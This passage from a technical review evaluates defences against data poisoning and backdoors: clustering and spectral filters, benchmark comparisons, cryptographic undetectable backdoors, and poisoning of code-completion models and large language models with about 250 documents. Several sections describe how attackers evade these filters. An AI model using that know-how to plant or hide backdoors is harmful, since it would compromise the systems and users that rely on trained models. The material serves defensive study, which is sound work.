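|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each MNIST digit | The digit before it | 10% | 99.97% | 99.96% |
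| MNIST 7, 8 and 9 merged | 4, 5 and 6 | 15% | 99.90% | 99.68% |
| Speed limit signs | Stop signs | 15% and 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Warning signs | Stop and speed limit signs | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| Negative reviews | Positive reviews | 10% | 100% | 100% |

Accuracy here is the share of examples that the filter correctly identifies as clean or poisoned. At a poison fraction of 10%, a filter that flagged nothing would be 90% accurate, so the F1 score is more informative. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the true positive rate and the share of flagged examples that are poisoned. Clustering the raw MNIST pixels at the same poison fraction gave an accuracy of 58.6% and an F1 score of 15.8%, so the separation comes mainly from what the network has learned.

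Chen and colleagues suggest that the method still worked on the varied classes because the network has to learn to tell a 6 from a 7, but doesn't have to tell 7, 8 and 9 apart once they share a label. In the last hidden layer, the poisoned images lay close to genuine images of their source classes, while the three merged digits were much less clearly separated from one another.

These are favourable conditions for the filter. All ten MNIST classes in the first row contained poison, so that test had no clean class to flag by mistake. The poison fraction was also never below 10%. Chen and colleagues could not plant a backdoor in the traffic-sign model by poisoning 10% or less of the target class. But in the SPECTRE experiments on CIFAR-10, 2.4% was enough for an attack that usually succeeded.

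To compare the decision rules, Chen and colleagues applied all three to ten classes, each in a poisoned and a clean version.

| Measure | Poisoned versions | Clean versions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of examples in the smaller cluster | 9% to 29% | 30% to 47% |
| Silhouette score | 0.09 to 0.33 | 0.07 to 0.11 |
| Ratio l/p from reclassification | 0 to 0.13 | 3.5 to 316 |

Reclassification separates poisoned from clean classes by a wide margin, and Chen and colleagues recommend it. Relative size separates them by only one percentage point, so a defender would have to guess the limit almost exactly. A limit of 35% catches every poisoned class but also flags two clean ones, the digit 4 and the merged digits. The silhouette scores overlap, and the warning-sign class scored 0.09 both with and without poison.

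### Repair, review and cost

With the size or silhouette rule, the method takes about as much computation as the spectral filter, because both require training two networks. Reclassification usually adds another training run. The defender can test all the suspect clusters in one run by leaving them all out of the training data. If they all turn out to be poisoned, the defender can keep the resulting network as the final one, because it was trained without them. If some turn out to be clean, the defender has to put them back and train again to benefit from them. Testing each class separately would take one training run per class.

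Relabelling takes less computation than retraining from scratch. On MNIST, continued training on only the relabelled images converged after 14 epochs, while a new network trained on the full data set took 80. In a model trained on data with 33% poison, relabelling reduced the error on a mix of clean and poisoned test images from 31–35% per class to at most 1.6%. However, relabelling a whole cluster gives the wrong label to any genuine examples in it. In the earlier example, the 12 images that the new network classified as speed limits may really be speed-limit signs.

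A person can check a cluster before acting on it. For images, Chen and colleagues propose viewing a mosaic of the cluster or the average of its images. A mosaic of the suspect images labelled as speed limits shows stop signs with notes on them. For text, they list the most prominent words. The negative reviews split into clusters of 4,798 and 479, and the smaller cluster's main words included the attacker's signature along with "good" and "fun", which are odd in negative reviews.

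### The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

Chen and colleagues released the method in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source Python library from IBM. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes an early version that could judge clusters by their relative size, the distance between them or how tightly the points in each are grouped. The current version supports only k-means clustering, according to the toolbox's documentation for *art.defences.detector.poison*, but the defender can choose the number of clusters and reduce the dimensions with PCA, ICA or t-SNE, which is mainly used to visualise data.

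The documentation lists two automatic rules, "smaller" and "distance". The "smaller" rule marks the smaller cluster as poisonous whatever its size, so it flags part of every class, including 480 images in the clean class that split into 520 and 480. On the ten clean classes in the original experiments, the smaller cluster held 40% of the examples on average, so a defender who deleted these clusters without further checks would lose a large part of a clean training set. Reclassification, which the toolbox provides as a separate step with a threshold set by the defender, can clear such clusters. By default, the toolbox's spectral filter also flags about half of each class, because it multiplies an expected poison rate of 33% by 1.5.

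If reclassification confirms that a cluster is poisoned, the toolbox relabels the examples with their suspected source class. It can then continue training the network for up to 50 epochs, with a default target of a backdoor success rate of at most 1%.

Other libraries make different choices, so two tests of "activation clustering" may not test the same filter. BackdoorBench, a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, reduces the dimensions with PCA. By default, trojanvision's *training_filtering* flags a cluster only if the silhouette score is above 0.1 and the cluster holds less than 35% of the class. On the original measurements, this rule would clear the clean digit 4, but it would still flag the clean merged digits and miss the poisoned warning signs.

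### What the split assumes and where it fails

Both filters need the poisoned examples to be a minority of their class and to lie apart from the clean ones in the representation. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the second condition fails for single-pixel triggers on CIFAR-10. The spectral filter also needs the poison to stretch the class along its direction of largest variance, and the defender has to guess the poison fraction. Activation clustering can find a group that stands apart in any of its ten components, and the size of the cluster determines how many examples to delete. But it needs two distinct groups. If the groups overlap, the spectral filter may still remove enough poison to stop the attack by ranking examples along one direction, while 2-means may split the class along some unrelated difference.

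Natural subgroups can produce such a difference. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) attacks a malware detector by poisoning 0.1% of the harmless programs in its training data and none of the malware. With a size limit of 35%, activation clustering would flag the malware class, which is clean, probably because malware comes in families of related programs. The silhouette scores were close to the suggested thresholds whether or not the model was poisoned. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) also found that scores overlapped between image sets with and without backdoor samples, and many clean sets scored among the highest. Its triggers came from weaknesses in normally trained models rather than from poisoned training data, so it is a less direct test of the filter.

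Chan and Ong (2019), in *Poison as a Cure*, avoid a fixed threshold by comparing the classes with one another. Instead of activations, they cluster gradients of the loss with respect to the input, and they look for the class whose two clusters differ most. This identified the target class in all 18 of their attacks on CIFAR-10. Always flagging the class with the largest difference would raise a false alarm on clean data, so Chan and Ong suggest a threshold based on the average of the other classes.

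Very rare poison is hard to find because separating a few examples barely reduces the total distance to the centres. Suppose ICA has rescaled every component to the same variance. Splitting an ordinary bell-shaped component down the middle removes about 64% of that component's variance. Splitting off the poison removes a share

ε(1 − ε)Δ² / (σ² + ε(1 − ε)Δ²)

of the variance of the component along which it stands out. Here ε is the poison fraction within the class, Δ is the distance between the clean and poisoned averages before rescaling, and σ is the standard deviation within each group. For this share to exceed 64%, the averages must be about 3.7σ apart at a poison fraction of 15%, 6.1σ at 5% and 13σ at 1%. If they are closer, 2-means does better by cutting the clean examples in half, and the poison ends up inside an ordinary-looking cluster.

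Using more clusters can isolate smaller groups. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) uses about 1,000 clusters to protect a classifier of spoken commands. This removes 99.78% of the poison, along with 7.42% of the clean data. Filtering only the most suspicious class reduced the loss of clean data more than tenfold. But when the poison came from a small source class, there was so little of it that the defence could filter the wrong class and remove no poison.

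If poison forms the majority of a class, the size rule fails in one of two ways. A class with 60% poison splits into 60% and 40% and passes as clean. A class with 85% poison is flagged, but the rule then deletes the genuine examples and keeps the poison. Reclassification can still detect the poison if the defender tests both clusters.

Retraining without the suspect cluster does not help against clean-label attacks. A speed-limit sign with a trigger and its correct label is still a speed-limit sign, so the retrained network will probably classify it as one. The ratio l/p is then high, and the defender keeps the poisoned examples. The premise that poisoned and clean examples produce different activations is also weaker here, because the network can recognise the poisoned images by the same features as the rest of their class.

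*Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2023) replaces both the clustering and the decision rule to handle these cases. Its clustering method, DBSCAN, searches for dense regions of any size and determines the number of clusters from the data. Chen and colleagues had tried DBSCAN and preferred 2-means for its speed and accuracy, but none of their poisoned groups was very small.

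To judge a cluster, Guo and colleagues calculate how its average representation differs from that of a few verified clean examples of the same class. They add this difference to the representations of clean examples from other classes. If the model then classifies most of them as the suspect class, the difference probably contains a trigger. The test does not depend on the cluster's size or on whether its labels are correct, so it can also detect clean-label backdoors and cases where most of a class is poisoned. Unlike activation clustering, it requires a small set of verified clean examples for every class.

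## How well the two filters detect poisoned data

The spectral filter and activation clustering both rely on latent separability, the assumption that poisoned and clean examples lie apart in the representation. How far it holds limits any fixed rule that judges an example by its representation:

true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ TV

TV is the total variation distance between the clean and the poisoned representations. It is 1 if the two groups never overlap and 0 if they have the same distribution. Suppose both groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 along the most informative direction. A filter that wrongly flags 5% of the clean examples can then catch at most 99% of the poison if the groups' averages are 4 apart, 26% if they are 1 apart, and 5% if they coincide, the same as deleting 5% of all examples at random.

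Several of the filters' worst results in independent tests come from data where the poison was not a minority of its class.

### When poison fills half the class

Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, tested both filters on a small residual network. The trigger was a white 3 × 3 square, and the attacker relabelled every image that carried it as one target class. Tamang's version of activation clustering flags the smaller cluster only if it holds at most 35% of the class. For the spectral filter, Tamang reports the AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one (0.5 is chance). The table gives averages over five runs on CIFAR-10; the second column is calculated from the class sizes.

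| Poison as a share of all images | Poison as a share of the target class | Attack success without filtering | Spectral AUROC | Poison found by clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 91.7% | 0.93 | 91.6% |
| 5% | 33% | 96.5% | 0.81 | 96.0% |
| 10% | 50% | 97.2% | 0.55 | 0% |

In the last row, the class contains 5,000 relabelled images and 5,000 genuine ones. Even if 2-means separates them perfectly, each cluster holds half the class, which is above the 35% limit. Tamang checked the saved results and found that clustering flagged none of the 50,000 images in any of the five runs.

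The spectral filter fails at the same point because of where the class average lies. If the poison makes up a share ε of the class and the clean and poisoned groups are Δ apart, the average lies εΔ from the clean group and (1 − ε)Δ from the poisoned one. The filter squares these distances, so a typical poisoned image scores ((1 − ε)/ε)² times as high as a typical clean one, ignoring variation within each group. That ratio is about 100 at 9% poison, 4 at 33% and 1 at 50%. Above 50%, the clean images score higher and the filter deletes them.

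The AUROC of 0.81 understates how well the spectral filter worked. Tamang ranks each image only within its own class, so the top third of every clean class gets the same ranks as the poison in the target class. Under this scoring, even a perfect filter would reach only 0.85 at 5% poison and 0.78 at 10%, so the spectral filter did well until the poison reached half the class.

On a two-class set of chest X-rays, clustering found more than 99% of the poisoned images at all three rates, probably because each class was large enough that the poisoned images remained a minority. On clean CIFAR-10 data, it flagged nothing in three of the five runs and about 3% of the images in the other two.

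### A large comparison on CIFAR-100

The largest independent comparison, *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), reviews 183 papers on backdoor defences and reports more than 3,000 new experiments. It tests the spectral filter but not activation clustering. The same arithmetic affects how to read its results. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, each with only 1% of the images, so poisoned images that make up a small share of the whole data set can outnumber the clean images in one class. The attack success rates below are averages over several attacks and four network designs. The middle column applies to attacks that change labels.

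| Poison as a share of all images | Poison as a share of the target class | Attack success after the spectral filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33% | 41.4% |
| 1% | 50% | 63.5% |
| 5% | 83% | 79.6% |
| 20% | 95% | 95.3% |

At poison fractions of 1% and above, the filter was working outside the conditions it was designed for, so the result is a poor measure of how well it finds rare poison. The result still matters to a defender because the attacker chooses the poison fraction. Neural attention distillation, which repairs a trained network using clean data and does not depend on the poison being a minority, kept average attack success between 21% and 33% at the same four rates.

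Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its default settings and acknowledge that this probably understates how well some of them can work. They repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times and found that attack success varied widely between runs for more than half of the defences. A result from a single training run, like those in the SPECTRE comparison, may therefore be partly due to chance.

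Their literature review explains why such problems went unnoticed. About 73% of the defences had been evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each, and only about 20% on ImageNet. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows the defence, and about 5% reported the defence's running time.

BackdoorBench tests every defence on the same attacks, networks and data to make results comparable. Its 2022 release tested nine defences, including both filters, against eight attacks at five poison rates. Abad and colleagues count 12 defences in the benchmark and criticise its narrow range of threat models.

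### Several attacks at once

A data set collected from the internet may contain poison from more than one attacker. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) put seven attacks at once into CIFAR-10 and six into GTSRB, the German traffic-sign data set. Each attack had its own target class, and no image carried two triggers. The poison made up about 8% of CIFAR-10 and 10% of GTSRB. The spectral filter deleted 15% of each class, and activation clustering used the silhouette rule. The team chose the settings on CIFAR-10 and kept them for GTSRB.

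The table gives the average attack success rate after retraining. BaDLoss is the team's own defence.

| Data set and setting | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | BaDLoss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one attack at a time | 79.2% | 66.3% | 21.7% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10, all attacks together | 81.1% | 83.2% | 46.4% | 8.0% |
| GTSRB, one attack at a time | 74.4% | 59.5% | 50.9% | 32.7% |
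| GTSRB, all attacks together | 89.2% | 88.8% | 80.8% | 10.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the spectral filter had the lowest average attack success rate, 46.4%, of the existing defences that left the network usable. (A defence based on image frequencies had a lower rate, but it deleted so much data that clean accuracy fell to 10%.) The spectral filter cut the success rate of three of the seven attacks to below 4%, but three others still succeeded more than 90% of the time, including the simplest, a four-pixel patch.

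One of those three attacks blends a faint dimple pattern into the whole image. The filter reduced its success rate from 99.9% to 1.9% when it was the only attack, but with the other attacks present, the rate after filtering was 99.8%. The target class contained no more poison than when this was the only attack, so the difference must come from the representations the network learned or from chance variation between training runs.

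A fixed deletion rate transfers badly to GTSRB. An average class holds 2.3% of the images, so an attack that poisons 1% of the data makes up about 30% of its target class. Deleting 15% of that class leaves at least half of the poison. Neither filter stopped the two blended patterns or the frequency attack on GTSRB. Even when each attack was used alone, its success rate stayed at 97% or higher. Both filters stopped the four-pixel patch when it was used alone. Alex and colleagues had doubled that attack's poison fraction to help the network learn it from larger images, so removing only part of the poison may have been enough to stop it.

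One attack can also make another more effective. On GTSRB, a single-pixel trigger succeeded 1% of the time alone and 93% of the time alongside the others, so a defender who tested each attack separately would have dismissed it as harmless. Alex and colleagues suspect that the patch, which sat in the same corner as the pixel, trained the network to respond to that part of the image.

BaDLoss requires 250 verified clean images. It tracks each training example's loss over 30 epochs and deletes the examples whose loss curves least resemble those of the clean images. With all the attacks present, it lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.8% to 88.4%. It deletes 40% of the training data, while the spectral filter deletes 15%, so some of BaDLoss's advantage may come from deleting more.

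### An attacker who knows the filter

None of these attackers tried to evade the filters, but the attacker in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (Tan and Shokri, 2019) does. This attacker trains the network before handing it to the victim, and so can make it represent clean and poisoned inputs alike. Latent separability then fails, TV approaches zero, and neither filter can tell the two kinds of input apart. However, the filters' usual threat model does not give the attacker this much control. A defender who trains a new network on the same data gets representations that the attacker did not shape.

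Qi, Xie and colleagues removed that limitation in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2023), where the attacker supplies only data and the defender trains the network. Tran and colleagues had argued that training amplifies the trigger because the trigger alone determines the poisoned label. Qi and colleagues showed that an attacker can choose poisoned data so that the trigger alone does not determine the label, and training then no longer has to give the trigger a large component of its own. The backdoor still worked, while the spectral filter, activation clustering and SPECTRE often missed most of the poison. Poisoned data therefore separates from clean data only under some attacks, and a filter's success against ordinary triggers does not predict its success against an attacker who expects the filter.

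An attack that is hidden in the representation may still be visible elsewhere. Abad and colleagues describe one of the attacks by Qi and colleagues as hidden in the representation but not in the image, and WaNet's warping as hidden in the image but not in the representation. Yet the spectral filter failed against WaNet in WaNet's original tests, so poisoned data can be separable from clean data by some measure and still get past a given filter. Abad and colleagues also mention an attack called Grond that is hidden in the image, the representation and the weights. Only nine of the 183 papers they reviewed measured how well the attacks were hidden.

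### Limits in principle

A better filter might defeat these particular attacks. Two theoretical results concern what no filter can do, under different assumptions about the attacker.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a customer who pays an outside service to train a model. The service returns either an honest model h or a backdoored one h′. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test D satisfies

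| P(D accepts h) − P(D accepts h′) | ≤ negl(n),

where n is a security parameter, such as the length of a secret key, and negl(n) is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of n.

Their more general construction can hide a backdoor in any classifier from a customer who can only query it. It relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model behaves exactly like the honest one unless the input carries a valid signature. Finding an input on which the two models differ would mean forging a signature, which is infeasible if one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and nearly all modern cryptography depends on their existence.

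The other construction stays hidden from a customer who can inspect the weights and the training data. It works only for certain simple models, including random Fourier features, in which training starts from randomly drawn features. The service tampers with those random draws but otherwise trains the model honestly. Detecting the tampering would require solving continuous learning with errors, a problem at least as hard as certain lattice problems that cryptographers believe even quantum computers cannot solve efficiently.

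The training data can be clean in both constructions, so a data filter has nothing to detect. The theorems do not apply when the defender both trains the model and draws the random numbers. The two filters can therefore protect only against people who supply data, not against whoever trains the model.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, without further assumptions, a trigger planted by an attacker who supplies data cannot be distinguished from a natural feature. Suppose a town puts yellow stickers on its speed-limit signs near schools, and someone collects correctly labelled photographs of them. An attacker who wants yellow stickers to mean "speed limit" could contribute exactly the same photographs. A filter has to treat the two data sets identically, so it either deletes legitimate photographs from the town's data or leaves the backdoor in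 the attacker's.

No amount of computation helps here, because the two data sets do not differ. A defender has to assume something about how triggers behave, and latent separability is one such assumption. Khaddaj and colleagues propose another, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the model's average output for the labelled class on examples with a given feature when k training examples have that feature. The feature's strength at k is

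g(k + 1) − g(k),

the gain from one more example. Their defence searches for the group of training examples that support one another most strongly in this sense.

Alex and colleagues cast some doubt on this assumption. They took it to imply that networks learn backdoored images more easily than clean ones, but they found attacks on CIFAR-10 that the network learned more slowly than clean images. A blended noise pattern was harder to learn than clean images when the poison fraction was low and easier when it was high. Speed of learning is not quite the same as strength, so this does not refute the assumption, but an attacker who can vary the poison fraction can probably also vary how strong the trigger looks.

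### Code models

Language models that complete or write code are a natural target for poisoning because they learn from public repositories that anyone can contribute to. In the earliest attacks, poisoned files combined insecure code with text that identified the intended victims, such as their copyright notice. The model then suggested the insecure code to those victims.

Both filters already struggled with such attacks in 2020 on two code-completion models, even though the defender could calibrate them on the attacker's poisoned files, which a real defender would not have. Depending on the attack, activation clustering wrongly flagged 34% to 88% of the clean inputs, and the spectral filter wrongly flagged 18% to 90%. In the worst cases, clustering missed 27% of the poisoned inputs and the spectral filter missed 61%.

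In *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024), Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger tested the spectral filter on a model with 350 million weights. They averaged the last hidden layer over all the tokens in a piece of code and ranked the whole training set together. Poison made up about 2% of the data. For nine of their ten attacks, deleting about 3% of the data removed 80% of the poison. Removing all of the poison required deleting 4% of the data for one attack and 85% for another.

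In the tenth attack, which Rubel and colleagues call prompt indexing, the trigger specifies which words from the victim's own file the model should copy into its suggestion. Deleting 2% of the data caught 31% of this poison. To catch 80%, the defender had to delete most of the training set. Rubel and colleagues give the share as 60% in their text and 67% in their table, and their other figures fit 67%. Deleting 67% of the files at random would have removed about 67% of the poison, so at that level the filter did only slightly better than chance.

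However, this attack hardly worked on the model used to test the filter. At a poison fraction of 2%, even its easiest version succeeded at most 23% of the time. On larger models it reached 93%, but only with a poison fraction of 10% and a choice among three to five words. A weak backdoor may leave a weak signature, as with the image triggers that networks learned poorly, so the result doesn't establish that the filter would miss a version of the attack that works.

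Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, examines a harder case, in which the poison has no trigger. Each training example pairs an English description with Python code. The attacker leaves the description alone and replaces the code with an insecure version that does the same job. Improta poisoned three models that turn descriptions into code, and neither filter could isolate the poison, even when activation clustering was tried with two ways of reducing dimensions and two ways of forming clusters.

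Improta applies the spectral filter to the representation from the encoder, the part of the model that reads the description. A poisoned example and its clean counterpart have the same description, so the encoder gives them the same representation. The filter can therefore detect poisoning only through a pattern in the descriptions the attacker chose. A filter that also represented the code would have more information, although insecure code often differs from secure code by a single function name or argument.

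Improta also ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known insecure patterns. Semgrep does not depend on the representation, but it produced false alarms and misses. Rubel and colleagues designed their attacks so that the complete insecure code never appears in the training data, and Semgrep found none of their manipulations. The spectral filter caught most of the poison in nine of the ten attacks, so it can be useful where pattern matching fails.

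### Language models without classes

Examining one label at a time helps both filters because it raises the proportion of poisoned examples in the data they search. A thousand poisoned images make up 2% of CIFAR-10 but 17% of their target class. Free text has no labels, so a filter for a language model lacks this advantage unless the defender finds another way to group the data.

*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) adapts both filters to a retriever, a model that finds documents for a search agent. The adapted filters examine all the search queries together, without labels. The clustering version splits the queries into two groups and treats the smaller one as suspicious. Like the "smaller" rule in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, it flags a group whether or not any query contains a trigger. With mixed queries, the split may well follow topic or length rather than the presence of a trigger.

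A different problem arises when the representations come from another model. *From Theory to Practice* (2025) applies the spectral filter to the worked examples in a language model's prompt, using representations from a small, separate sentence encoder. The encoder was never trained on the poisoned examples, so training has not amplified the trigger in its representations. They can reveal text that is unusual in itself, but not how the poison affects the language model.

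The hardest obstacle for the filters may be how few poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a short trigger phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant it at every model size, while 100 did not work reliably at any size.

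The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poison fraction was

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%.

The poisoned fraction of the training data was 0.0035% for the smallest model, which was trained on about 12 billion tokens. The attack worked about as well on a larger model, where the fraction was more than 20 times smaller. A threat model that limits the attacker to a fixed percentage of the data is therefore a poor way to estimate the danger for large models, because the attacker's work hardly grows with the data set.

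When poisoned documents make up 0.00016% of the data, the sufficient condition for the spectral filter requires the poisoned and clean averages to be about 1,900 standard deviations apart, compared with 24 at 1%. Real data can separate at smaller distances, but the poisoned documents would still have to lie about 790 standard deviations out to double the variance along their own direction. For 2-means to split off the poison instead of cutting an ordinary bell-shaped component in half, the distance would have to be about 630 standard deviations, or about 1,000 if ICA has first rescaled every component to the same variance.

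Grouping the documents would help if it gathered the poison in one group. If clean and poisoned documents have the same average length, the 260 billion tokens make up about 155 million documents. If the defender sorts these into 10,000 equal groups by content and all the poison lands in one, the poison makes up 1.6% of that group, and the required distance drops to about 19 standard deviations. An attacker who spreads the poisoned documents over many subjects would undo most of this gain.

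False alarms matter less here than they do for small data sets. A developer who collects text from the web could spare 1% of it, or about 1.5 million documents, to remove most of the 250 poisoned ones. But it is difficult to rank the poisoned documents within that 1%, and the developer must first pay to train a model on the unfiltered data. The result also concerns a simple backdoor that produces gibberish. It does not establish that 250 documents could plant a more complicated behaviour, or that a backdoor would survive all the later training a commercial model receives.

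Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that defenders of language models should not count on having the training data. The attacker may have deleted the poisoned examples after training, or the defender may be an outside auditor with access only to the weights. Neither filter can run without the data, so the defender has to look for the trigger in the model itself.

Hughes and colleagues planted simple backdoors in models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights and assumed that the defender already knew what the backdoor does, such as making the model comply with harmful requests. Methods that optimise a prompt to produce this behaviour never recovered the planted trigger, because they found ordinary jailbreaks first. A method that also measured how sharply each candidate word disturbed the weights responsible for refusals recovered the trigger 42% of the time. They think a defender who does not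 know the attacker's goal cannot succeed, because many harmless phrases also change how a language model responds, such as an instruction to answer in Spanish, and only the attacker's goal distinguishes a backdoor from these.

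## Defences facing the other kind of attack, and defences combined

An attacker who can add images to a training set may also be able to change the images given to the trained classifier. A defender then needs to know whether one defence can stop both attacks, and whether two defences interfere with each other. Adversarial training is the obvious candidate for stopping both, since a network that resists small changes to an image might also resist a trigger.

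### Does adversarial training stop backdoors?

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that adversarial training can make a network more vulnerable to backdoor attacks. They put a sticker in the corner of training images from the target class and left the labels correct. The sticker was 3 × 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 21 × 21 on ImageNet. They then trained one network normally on this data and another with PGD adversarial training.

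| Data set | ℓ∞ training budget | Robust accuracy, ordinary → adversarial training | Attack success, ordinary → adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0% → 93.4% | 17.2% → 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0% → 48.9% | 64.1% → 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 8/255 | 0.1% → 18.4% | 3.9% → 65.4% |

The CIFAR-10 attacker put stickers on 5% of all the training images, which is half of the target class. When the attacker poisoned only 1%, attack success was 15.2% with ordinary training and 88.9% with adversarial training. Interval bound propagation, which trains networks to be provably robust, also raised attack success on CIFAR-10, from 81.8% to 100% with 0.5% poison.

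The proposed explanation is that adversarial training makes a network rely on features that small changes cannot reverse, such as a sticker. A training attack with a budget of 8/255 can darken a white pixel only from 1 to 0.97, so the sticker remains a reliable clue to the target label while fainter clues become useless. This does not explain why adding layers that denoise a network's internal features raised attack success on CIFAR-10 to 99.6% without adversarial training, while robust accuracy stayed at 0%.

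The paper's NeurIPS meta-review (2020) recommended a narrower claim, that robust networks more readily learn triggers that agree with the label. The experiments fit this claim, since every poisoned image had its correct label. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) still summarises the literature's general observation as a trade-off between the two kinds of robustness.

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, obtained the opposite result on MNIST. They added a faint "X" to one corner of each poisoned image, changing no pixel by more than 0.3, and gave the image the wrong label. With ordinary training, the backdoor worked almost every time when at least 5% of the data were poisoned. With PGD training at a budget of 0.3, it worked at most 5% of the time for the target digit 0 and at most 6% for any of the ten digits, even when 30% of the data were poisoned.

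Here the trigger changes each pixel by no more than 0.3, the limit used in adversarial training. If no change within that limit can alter the network's prediction on an image, adding the "X" cannot alter it either. The attack's success rate on a set of images therefore cannot exceed the share of those images that the network misclassifies under some change within the limit.

A robust network also cannot fit the poison, because it would have to label a 3 as "3" and the same 3 with a faint "X" as "0", although the two images differ by no more than the perturbation budget. The adversarially trained network misclassified 2% of the training images when the data were clean, and 7%, 17%, 22% and 33% when the poison fraction was 5%, 15%, 20% and 30%. The error rose by almost exactly the poison fraction, as it would if the network had learned almost none of the false labels.

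Manoj and Blum propose treating higher-than-expected robust error on the training set as a warning that the defender should inspect the data. In their test, this error rose from 9% on clean data to 13% at a poison fraction of 5%, and to 41% at 30%. The defender has to know what error to expect from clean data, and the lowest poison fractions would be hard to notice. The warning also depends on false labels, because stickers on correctly labelled images give a robust network nothing contradictory to fit.

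### Triggers outside the training budget

In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) varied both the backdoor trigger and the type of perturbation used in adversarial training. Besides ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, they trained against spatial attacks, which move pixels slightly instead of changing their colours. A small shift can break up a checkerboard patch that an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 barely alters.

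On CIFAR-10, spatial training reduced the success of a 3 × 3 patch from 100% to 3.0%, with 84.2% clean accuracy. Training on random spatial distortions gave about the same clean accuracy but left attack success at 45.0%, so searching for the worst distortions matters. Against a faint picture of Hello Kitty blended over the whole image, ℓ∞ training at only 4/255 cut attack success from 98.5% to 4.6%. With spatial training, that trigger still worked about 80% of the time.

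The three studies look less contradictory side by side.

| Study and data set | Trigger | Training changes | Attack success after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 3 × 3 sticker | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 99.9% |
| Manoj and Blum, MNIST | Faint "X", at most 0.3 per pixel | ℓ∞, 0.3 | At most 6% |
| Gao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 3 × 3 patch | ℓ∞, 12/255 | 100% |
| Gao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 3 × 3 patch | Spatial | 3.0% |
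| Gao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Faint whole-image blend | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 4.6% |

Adversarial training stopped the triggers that the attack used in training could imitate or disrupt. A patch that turns black pixels white far exceeds an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Turning a 3 × 3 block from black to white is an ℓ2 change of 5.2, roughly ten times the usual budget of 0.5. This fits the finding by Weng and colleagues that ℓ2 training left the CIFAR-10 sticker as effective as ℓ∞ training did.

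Size cannot be the whole explanation. A blend with 10% opacity can change a colour value by up to 25 steps, so training can weaken such a trigger even when it is not entirely inside a budget of 4/255. Labels also differ between the studies. At a larger ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, two experiments used 3 × 3 patches that lie far outside the budget, but their results were very different. Gao and colleagues report attack success close to 0%, while Weng and colleagues report 100%. One likely reason is the amount of poison, which was 0.5% of the data in the first experiment and 5% in the second, or about 5% and 50% of the target class. Both networks would be unattractive to deploy because their clean accuracies were about 70% and 63%.

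A defender does not know the trigger in advance, so Gao and colleagues combine spatial training with ℓ∞ training at 2/255. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, this lowered average attack success from 97.2% to 2.4%, and clean accuracy from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, average attack success fell to 5.5%, but clean accuracy fell by almost 20 points, to 56.2%. Neural attention distillation kept more clean accuracy on both data sets but stopped fewer attacks, and it needs a set of clean images, which the combined training does not.

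These figures provide little evidence about evasion, because the experiments measured only clean accuracy and backdoor success, and the ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 is a quarter of the usual one for CIFAR-10 defences. The test against an adaptive attacker is also weak, because it used plain ℓ∞ training at 8/255 instead of the combined method. The attack succeeded less than 3% of the time, but it succeeded only 48.7% of the time against an undefended network, and Gao and colleagues suspect that their optimisation was at fault.

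### Small changes to every training image

Adversarial training is better supported as a defence against one kind of availability poisoning, in which the attacker slightly changes the training images, keeps their labels correct, and tries to ruin the accuracy of any model trained on them. A company might do this to a data set before releasing it, to stop competitors from using it to build a good classifier.

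Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, proved that adversarial training limits the damage. Write x̂ for the poisoned version of a clean image x, and suppose the attacker has moved no image by more than ε. Then for any classifier f,

E[ L(f(x), y) ] ≤ E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x̂ + δ), y) ].

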